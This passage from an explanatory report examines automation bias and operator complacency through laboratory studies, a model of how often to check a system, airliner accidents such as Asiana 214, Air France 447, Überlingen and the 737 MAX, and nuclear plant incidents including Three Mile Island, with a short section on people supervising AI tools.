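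The same experiment tested several remedies. Neither ordering participants to verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each message had a significant effect. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the number of false instructions participants followed to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omissions. In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

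### Trust, self-confidence and visible errors

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changed over time in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people could run the pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic control. In their 1992 experiment, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually. In their 1994 experiment, which also examined self-confidence, people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they trusted their own ability more. An operator whose skill has faded may therefore leave the automation on without trusting it any more than before.

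In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. They expected it to do well at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector. Explaining why the detector might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

This quick loss of trust can protect people from complacency only when they notice the error, and people who have stopped checking notice fewer errors. An operator who rejects a good aid after one obvious mistake can therefore keep relying on a bad one whose mistakes go unnoticed.

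### How often is it worth checking?

Suppose each check costs c, the system fails at an average rate of r per hour, and each hour of undetected failure costs L. Someone who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checking. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the next check finds it. The expected cost is:

cost per hour = c/T + rLT/2

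A longer interval saves on checks but lets failures run on. The cost is lowest where a small increase in T saves exactly as much as it adds, which happens when c/T² = rL/2. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2c ÷ rL)

In the table, a check costs 1 unit and an undetected failure costs 200 units an hour.

| Average time between failures | Interval between checks | Cost of checks per 1,000 hours | Cost of failures per 1,000 hours | Total |
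|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 hour (best) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 1 hour | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 hours | 10 hours (best) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 hours | 100 hours | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

A hundredfold fall in failures justifies checking one tenth as often. Someone who cut checks in proportion to failures would check only one hundredth as often, and the total loss would be five times the lowest possible. The loss would be just as large for someone who kept checking every hour out of caution. Most of the students in Bliss and colleagues' study followed a similar proportional rule, matching how often they responded to alarms to how often the alarms were accurate.

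Workload also affects c. If other duties make a check four times as burdensome, the best interval between checks doubles. This is one reason the same operator might reasonably check a gauge less often on a busy shift than on a quiet one.

Even with perfect checking, failures in the more reliable system last five hours on average before anyone finds them, compared with half an hour in the less reliable one. The more reliable system fails far less often, but each failure does ten times as much harm.

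The formula assumes that a failure continues until someone checks, that every check finds it and that harm builds up steadily. It fits a slow leak better than an autopilot fault close to the ground, where a few seconds may decide the outcome. The operator also has to know r. An operator who notices only a quarter of the failures and estimates r from those will underestimate it fourfold and wait twice as long as they should between checks. Checking less often may then lead them to notice an even smaller share of the failures.

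### Does a missed failure show complacency?

Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments will sometimes be looking at one when another fails, however well they divide their attention. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than they should have. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, add that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor system design.

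The interval model supports the objection. Suppose a fault appears for one hour and then clears. Someone who checks every ten hours, the best interval for the reliable system in the table, will miss it nine times in ten. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, but we cannot tell from that number alone whether people checked too seldom.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* responds to Moray's challenge by assigning penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties. But they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less so. In this model, unlike in the interval formula, the best pattern of checking doesn't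 depend on how reliable the automation is. The penalties a researcher assumes can therefore affect whether a person counts as complacent.

The objection has less force against the experiments on false instructions. An instruction arrives at a known moment, and comparing it with a gauge on the same screen takes a glance. When c is that small, checking is nearly always worthwhile. The students without an aid caught 97% of the unannounced events while doing the same steering task, so it was possible to steer and monitor the gauges at the same time.

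The students had some excuse, because those with the aid got more right overall and were scored on total correct responses, which gave the 12 bad events no extra weight. The pilots are harder to excuse because they knew which other indicators to look at and thought that a shutdown without them was the less safe choice.

### Lost skill and the ironies of automation

An operator who notices a failure must then take over, and Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process control, considered what happens at that point. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and step in when conditions become abnormal.

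Automation makes both of these duties harder. People can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Without practice, operators lose their manual skill and the working knowledge of a plant that comes from running it. Someone controlling a process by hand also knows what it has been doing for the past hour, but someone called in after a failure has to work that out while the situation gets worse. The operator now handles only the abnormal cases, which demand more skill than routine ones. Bainbridge therefore found it ironic that a more advanced control system may make the human contribution more crucial.

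If engineers gave a decision to a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator can't properly check that decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills from years of manual control, and that their successors will have no chance to learn those skills. Supervision of a new system may therefore look safer than it will be after the first operators retire.

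Pilots provide some evidence on lost skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots were good at noticing simple failures, such as a faulty airspeed indicator or altimeter, but poor at troubleshooting them. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but Casner added that pilots don't really learn how to plan such an investigation, so they may never have had the skill to lose. The colonoscopy research discussed with the medical evidence compares doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI.

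### More automation, better routine work, worse recovery

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. At low degrees of automation, a machine gathers information or helps to interpret it. At higher degrees it recommends or selects an action, and at the highest it carries the action out. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

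The losses were most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A nurse whose hospital program plots a patient's falling blood pressure still has to work out what is wrong, but a nurse whose program names a drug and a dose may skip that step and then be less able to see that the drug is wrong. Results from reactor simulators, discussed later, cast doubt on whether the trade-off holds for trained crews in realistic work.

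If it does hold, a higher degree of automation is a good bargain only when the routine gains outweigh the extra harm from failures.

### Do the findings apply to present AI tools?

The early experiments used gauges and simple alerts. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in people working with AI, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Several of the older findings still hold. People accept wrong recommendations, and they are less likely to do so when they put more effort into verification. Earlier reviews found that experience may reduce over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and the newer studies suggest that expertise and knowledge of AI both affect how people respond.

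AI tools can also explain their advice, unlike the aid in Skitka's experiment. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. An explanation makes checking easier only if it helps the reader find mistakes, and a fluent justification of a wrong answer may make the mistake harder to find.

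The monitoring results are less certain to apply to AI systems. Romeo and Conti use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, and they searched for studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which a person typically considers one recommendation at a time. Such decisions are more like the false engine fire than Parasuraman and colleagues' half-hour sessions, so the review is weaker evidence on whether people lose vigilance while supervising an AI system for hours. Checking may also take much more work than it did in the early experiments. A student could compare an instruction with a gauge at a glance, but a doctor verifying an AI summary of a long medical record may have to read the record.

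## How has misplaced trust contributed to airliner accidents?

Laboratory studies can only imitate automation failing in flight. Airliners record instrument readings and what the pilots say, so after a crash investigators can compare what a crew relied on with what the aircraft was doing. In the crashes described here, one crew expected an automatic system to do something it was not doing, another did not act on a correct warning, and a third obeyed the wrong one of two instructions. In the last two crashes, a manufacturer relied on pilots to do more than they could. Misplaced trust was never the only cause, and a recording can't prove what a pilot believed.

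### Automation modes and Asiana 214

A mode is a setting that determines what an automatic system controls and what its target is. On a Boeing 777, the autopilot steers and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. In speed mode, the autothrottle adjusts the thrust to hold a chosen speed. In flight level change mode, it sets the thrust for a climb or descent, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pilot then disconnects the autopilot, there may be no automatic control of speed.

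The autothrottle also has a hold mode, in which it leaves the thrust levers wherever the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing created this mode so that pilots could adjust the thrust for a while without switching the autothrottle off.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco in good visibility but without the radio beam that usually guides aircraft down to the runway. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was well above the proper path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. Because the crew had earlier set a target altitude of 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected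 the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into hold mode. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed the change.

At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the right speed for landing, but it was slowing quickly and its engines were still idling. It was also descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon such an approach, but they continued and the speed kept dropping. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by NTSB investigators, records that the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It hit a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

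The crew had the information they needed. The instruments showed the mode and the speed, the thrust levers were at idle, and lights beside the runway turned red as the aircraft sank too low. The crew also came close to getting the protection they expected from the autothrottle. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws guidance bars on the display. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. The pilots turned each one off, but never had both off at the same time.

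In Lee and See's terms, this was a failure of specificity. The pilot was right to trust the autothrottle to hold the speed in most modes, but extended that trust to a mode in which it was not designed to do so. Making the autothrottle more reliable would not have helped, since it worked as designed throughout.

It is harder to judge how much to blame the crew. The broadcaster KQED reported Asiana's view that the pilots reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. AIN's *Asiana 214* noted that the system had confused other 777 pilots too. When pilots share the same false belief about a machine, the cause is probably a problem with design or training. The NTSB listed the crew's failures to monitor the speed and to abandon the approach among the probable causes, but it also blamed the system's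 complexity, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it, and fatigue. The instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to require better training on the autothrottle and to review how the 777 controls its speed.

### The warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris while its captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the BEA's final report, the autopilot disconnected, and the less experienced of the two copilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

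A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot applied full thrust but kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots soon realised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that fault. One display was correct again after 29 seconds. The copilot who was not flying saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked several times for a descent. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but good enough to manage the flight in the short term. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning.

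The BEA offers several possible reasons without choosing between them. The stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, so the crew may have taken it for a false alarm. Nothing on the displays confirmed it. The copilot who was flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Part of the pilots' training made this mistake more likely, because it taught that both a stall and excessive speed cause shaking. With other alerts sounding, the crew may not have recognised the stall warning at all, in which case they could not have trusted or distrusted it.

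The flight director may also have misled the copilot. Its bars had disappeared and then reappeared, directing the copilot to raise the nose, because it had changed to a mode that aimed for a climb. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching the flight director off. The BEA thinks the copilot likely followed the bars. If so, the copilot relied too much on the flight director and too little on the stall warning. Advice to trust automation less would not have helped, because the copilot needed to ignore the bars but obey the warning.

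The design of the stall warning made matters worse. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it made the data valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it.

The crew were poorly prepared for this. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings had often doubted the stall warning, and many had not applied the procedure for that fault, but the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had not recognised the pattern. They considered the risk under control because the procedure existed and they expected pilots to diagnose the fault quickly enough to use it.

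### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) that detects nearby aircraft. It first alerts the crew to traffic and then, if a collision looks likely, issues a command such as "climb" or "descend", called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The system does not depend on air traffic control, and at the time of this accident the controller had no automatic way of learning which advisories TCAS had issued.

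On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The timings come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
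|---|---|
| 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent instruction would have kept the required separation |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
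| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's commander had already ordered the descent when TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, issued an instruction to climb. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out the instruction, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot repeated the point later, without effect. Crew training that grew out of accidents such as the 1977 Tenerife collision is meant to make it easier to challenge a commander in this way.

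The two aircraft had each descended about 1,110 feet when they collided. If both crews had relied on the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed safely beneath it. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS, as the Boeing's crew did. The Boeing's crew had no instruction from the controller to weigh against TCAS, and the BFU concluded that they had reacted correctly.

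The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller, who spoke first and sounded urgent. They had been watching the Boeing on their display and had seen its lights, so an instruction to avoid it made sense. But they could not know that the controller had not foreseen the Boeing's descent. The controller also told them the traffic was to their right when it was to their left. The BFU thought they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It could not tell whether the commander distrusted TCAS, had great confidence in controllers or did not know that the other aircraft would probably receive the opposite command.

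The manuals gave conflicting guidance. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when crews lost contact with controllers. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator.

In Zurich, a second controller was resting, as managers had allowed for years, which left one person working at two stations on two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger 128 seconds before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

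### How well do pilots follow TCAS now?

After the accident, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a TCAS command even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, states that pilots must do so immediately. Crews who follow this rule no longer have to choose between TCAS and the controller, as the Tupolev's commander did.

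Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), researchers at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, used radar data from busy European airspace in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* to check how pilots responded to 1,176 commands from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Their article *What's Going On Up There?* reports that pilots followed only 38% of commands and either did not follow or moved opposite to 58%. Performance had improved considerably by 12 seconds after the command, but pilots still flew almost a third of commands incorrectly.

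A check at eight seconds is too strict for some commands. The international standard allows a pilot five seconds to react, followed by an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A level aircraft told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. A pilot who met the standard exactly would therefore take 8.1 seconds and just miss the cut-off. Radar also records the time of a command only to within about four seconds.

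The researchers therefore added a second method that allowed for reaction time and acceleration. FlightGlobal reported that correct compliance with "climb" and "descend" commands still never exceeded 30%, and that as many as 22% of responses were in the opposite direction, which a strict time limit can't explain. The study did not examine why pilots responded as they did, so it can't show how much of the failure came from distrust rather than surprise, poor technique or sight of the other aircraft.

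Pilots get little practice with real TCAS commands. The study recorded 1,256 first commands in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet one roughly every nine years. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes one function that prevents some of these alerts and another that lets the autopilot fly the required manoeuvre. The second prevents slow or wrong pilot responses in most encounters, but gives the pilot another automatic system to monitor.

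### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

On the 737 MAX, some of the misplaced trust was Boeing's. The company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. The original version used only one sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

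On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew faced a false stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, then gave control to the first officer, who used them less. The aircraft dived into the sea, and 189 people died.

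Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and reached their destination. The existing procedure could therefore work for pilots who had never heard of MCAS. The crew didn't record this remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning of what they might face.

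After the earlier crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond (FAA, 2022). On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew had guidance, and they switched off the stabiliser motor. But they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and at the resulting speed they could not turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

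In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed they would in the aircraft's safety assessments. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB concluded that multiple alerts could increase pilots' workload, and that the combination of alerts had not prompted the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing's original simulator tests had not included all the alerts that a faulty sensor would cause.

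Boeing had seen evidence that pilots might respond to a runaway stabiliser more slowly than it assumed. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that designers expected a response within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing had reason to expect a trained pilot to handle a stabiliser fault that occurred alone and was easy to recognise. It had not measured how reliably pilots would handle one accompanied by a false stall warning and conflicting instruments. Before Air France 447, regulators had similarly assumed that pilots would handle a loss of airspeed readings. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions but did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once.

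Other failures contributed to both crashes. A repair shop had miscalibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor, and the airline's mechanics did not detect the error. The American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report didn't adequately cover how the Ethiopian crew had flown, including the thrust setting they left unchanged. Better flying might have saved flight 302, but if an aircraft requires every crew to diagnose a problem quickly and accurately, some crews will eventually fail to do so. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying with its new directive in place, and grounded it only after the second crash.

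### Can pilots still fly by hand?

In all these accidents except Überlingen, the crews ended up controlling aircraft that automation normally flew. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought the pilot would have been more likely to notice the falling speed and add power if he had flown manually more often.

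Experiments on lost skill have had mixed results. Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill, but they had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next. Those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

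*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found clearer signs of lost hand-flying skill. When 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The long-haul and short-haul pilots may have differed in other ways, and Casner's sample was small. Still, both studies support regular practice in handling the aircraft, working out its position and identifying what has failed.

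For the FAA's 2013 review of flight-path automation, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots studied accidents, incidents and observations of normal flights. The group found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. It also found weaknesses in manual flying, and that confusion about automation modes persisted despite better training and design. The observations of normal flights showed pilots regularly dealing with equipment faults and other problems that never became accidents, and so would not appear in accident reports.

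### Has automation made flying safer?

Flying has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline Safety* that a passenger's risk of dying fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. According to IATA, airlines had one accident of any kind for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–2024. In 2024 they had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one for every 5.8 million.

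Automation is only part of the reason flying became safer, because engines, weather forecasting, training and regulation also improved. There is more direct evidence for particular systems. Terrain warnings addressed what had been one of the main causes of airline deaths, despite the false alarms caused by navigation interference. Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control on aircraft whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits than on the previous generation. Airbus sells such aircraft, and newer aircraft may also go to better-run airlines, so the comparison probably overstates the effect. Michalski and Drozdowski found that correctly following commands from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, increased the vertical distance between aircraft.

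When the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, announced the Asiana findings, he blamed over-reliance on systems the crew did not fully understand but also said that automation had made aviation safer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). Accident rates strongly support his second point, but they do not show that the present balance between pilots and automation is the best available. The same systems might prevent more deaths if crews understood their modes better.

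### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers and some airlines have proposed going further, with one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and eventually with only one pilot on board. A study for EASA, published in 2025, examined both ideas and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two. The pilot at the controls could fall ill or asleep unnoticed, the resting pilot could wake too groggy to help, and there would be no second person to catch mistakes. US airline rules require at least two pilots.

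The accidents suggest how much time a resting pilot might have to return and help. On Air France 447, the captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was in a deep stall, and the BEA thought recovery was probably no longer possible. A lone pilot would have had nobody asking for a descent, although the two pilots there did not save the aircraft either. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's copilot had left for the toilet shortly before TCAS sounded. The captain flew the manoeuvre correctly alone, but the crew took 23 seconds to tell the controller, partly because the radio was busy.

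AI might eventually do some of the second pilot's work, such as monitoring the flight and cross-checking decisions. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed guidance on the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them in aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on the subject separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. Pilots would find it harder to form specific trust in a system that keeps learning, because it might no longer behave as it did when they used it last year.

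## How far do reactor operators trust instruments and automation?

Reactor operators can't see the core, so they can check a reading only against other readings, whereas a pilot in clear weather can check an instrument by looking out of the window. A typical control-room crew has a supervisor, an operator for the reactor and another for the turbine and its water supply. They change the plant's power, test safety equipment, respond to alarms and follow written procedures.

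When a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, a reactor's protection system automatically drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. If pressure falls too low, the system also starts emergency pumps. The core still needs water after shutdown because the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of its full-power output. Operators can turn the emergency pumps down or off, as they did at Three Mile Island.

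### Three Mile Island

The main official account of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is the October 1979 report of a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Less heat then left the reactor, so its pressure rose.

| Time from the start | Event |
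|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A relief valve opens to let out steam |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open, and its light goes out |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically as pressure falls |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut the other's flow to a trickle |
| 8 minutes | An operator discovers closed valves in the backup supply to the steam generators and opens them |
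| 73 and 101 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew close a backup valve, which ends the leak |

The light on the control panel showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open, not whether the valve was open. When the light went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water, more than a third of its coolant.

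The water-level reading misled them more seriously. It came from the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds water with steam above it. While the rest of the system is full of water, the level in this tank is a good guide to how much water the whole system holds. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank. As pressure fell, water elsewhere boiled, and the steam pushed water into the tank and towards the leak. The level in the tank therefore rose while the reactor was losing water.

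The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. When they saw its water level rising, they cut the emergency flow of water. No instrument measured the water above the core, and their training simulator could not reproduce a rise in the pressuriser level while pressure fell.

Several correct readings pointed to the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and a written procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high temperatures there and dismissed the reading. The gauges for the tank that collected the leaking water were on the back of the control panels. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Later that morning, technicians measured temperatures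 above 2,000°F at the top of the core, but managers doubted them because other readings were much lower.

Even a weak suspicion that the relief valve was leaking justified closing the backup valve under the rule for acting on a warning, because closing it would have done almost no harm and would soon have shown whether the suspicion was right. The crew eventually closed it, but they took almost another hour to restore the full emergency flow. About half the core melted. The containment building contained most of the radioactive material, and later studies found no detectable effect on public health.

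A relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was at low power, and the crew found the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

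The Kemeny commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It blamed their mistakes largely on poor training, confusing procedures, control room design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The crew relied too much on a light and a level gauge and too little on automatic cooling that was working correctly.

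### How plants build in limited trust

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to indicate the actual position of relief valves. It also required instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling and whether the core has enough water.

Plants don't depend on one sensor for automatic protection. Suppose four sensors measure the pressure, and the reactor shuts down when any two of them read too high. If each fails to respond 1% of the time, independently of the others, protection fails only when at least three fail together:

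4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about once in 250,000 demands. The arrangement also prevents a single faulty sensor from shutting the plant down needlessly. But if 5% of sensor failures have a cause that disables all four at once, such as a shared calibration mistake, protection fails about once in 2,000 demands, and a fifth identical sensor would barely help.

On 25 February 1983, an automatic shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The protection system correctly signaled for a shutdown, but both breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. The crew shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment.

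Plants can make instruments and safety systems less likely to fail for the same reason by using equipment that works in different ways, an approach called diversity. Since 1984, US rules have required pressurised-water plants to have a separate system, which works differently from the normal protection system, to stop the turbine and start the backup water supply if the reactor fails to shut down. Whatever the instruments depend on has to be diverse too. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, heat boiled away the water in a reference pipe that Unit 1's level gauge relied on, and the gauge showed water above the top of the fuel when the core was already badly damaged.

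Procedures also changed after Three Mile Island. Previously, crews had to identify an accident before they could choose the right emergency procedure. Newer procedures let them respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, while they are still working out the cause. These help less when the plant's condition doesn't match what the procedure's writers expected. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, reports that in standard accident scenarios, ratings of how well a crew reasoned together had no relation to how long it took to diagnose the problem (a correlation of 0.01). In complex scenarios, crews with higher ratings tended to be faster (a correlation of −0.60). US rules let a senior operator approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if it is needed immediately to protect the public.

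In its 2011 policy on safety culture, the NRC expects staff to have a questioning attitude, which includes looking for discrepancies and avoiding complacency. The crew at Three Mile Island questioned the hot pipe but accepted a harmless explanation. It is safer to treat the more dangerous explanation as true until an independent measurement disproves it.

Another reform put an engineer, the shift technical advisor, on each US crew to give independent advice. In experiments with Swedish operators, advisors sometimes helped but did not generally improve crews' performance. Bye thinks this may be because the advisors joined in the crew's work and took on tasks from the supervisor. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room.

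### Does more automation make failures worse?

Control rooms increasingly use computerised procedures, which can check whether the conditions for a step are met and sometimes carry out the step. Pooled results from 18 experiments showed that with more automation, people did routine work better but recovered from failures less well. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack model, because taller trees fall harder.

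Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) doubt that the model applies to reactor crews. IFE has a laboratory at Halden where professional crews run full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant rather than a single task.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), which analyses an experiment from 2002 in which eight licensed crews worked with four versions of a procedure, one manual and three with increasing automation. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island, and the right response was to close a backup valve. More automation made no significant difference to how quickly or how well crews dealt with the failure, or to their workload. Crews' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant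 was doing, improved with more automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), also by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that only 4 of the 18 pooled studies tested anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Licensed operators have colleagues, procedures and years of training to help them when automation fails.

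They also doubt that a complex plant has a single degree of automation. When they tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment by degree of automation, they could get almost any ranking, depending on whether they measured the number of automatic actions, their duration or the manual work those actions replaced. Some airlines had a similar problem with the rigidly defined levels of automation they first used, and dropped them because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't fit an ordered scale.

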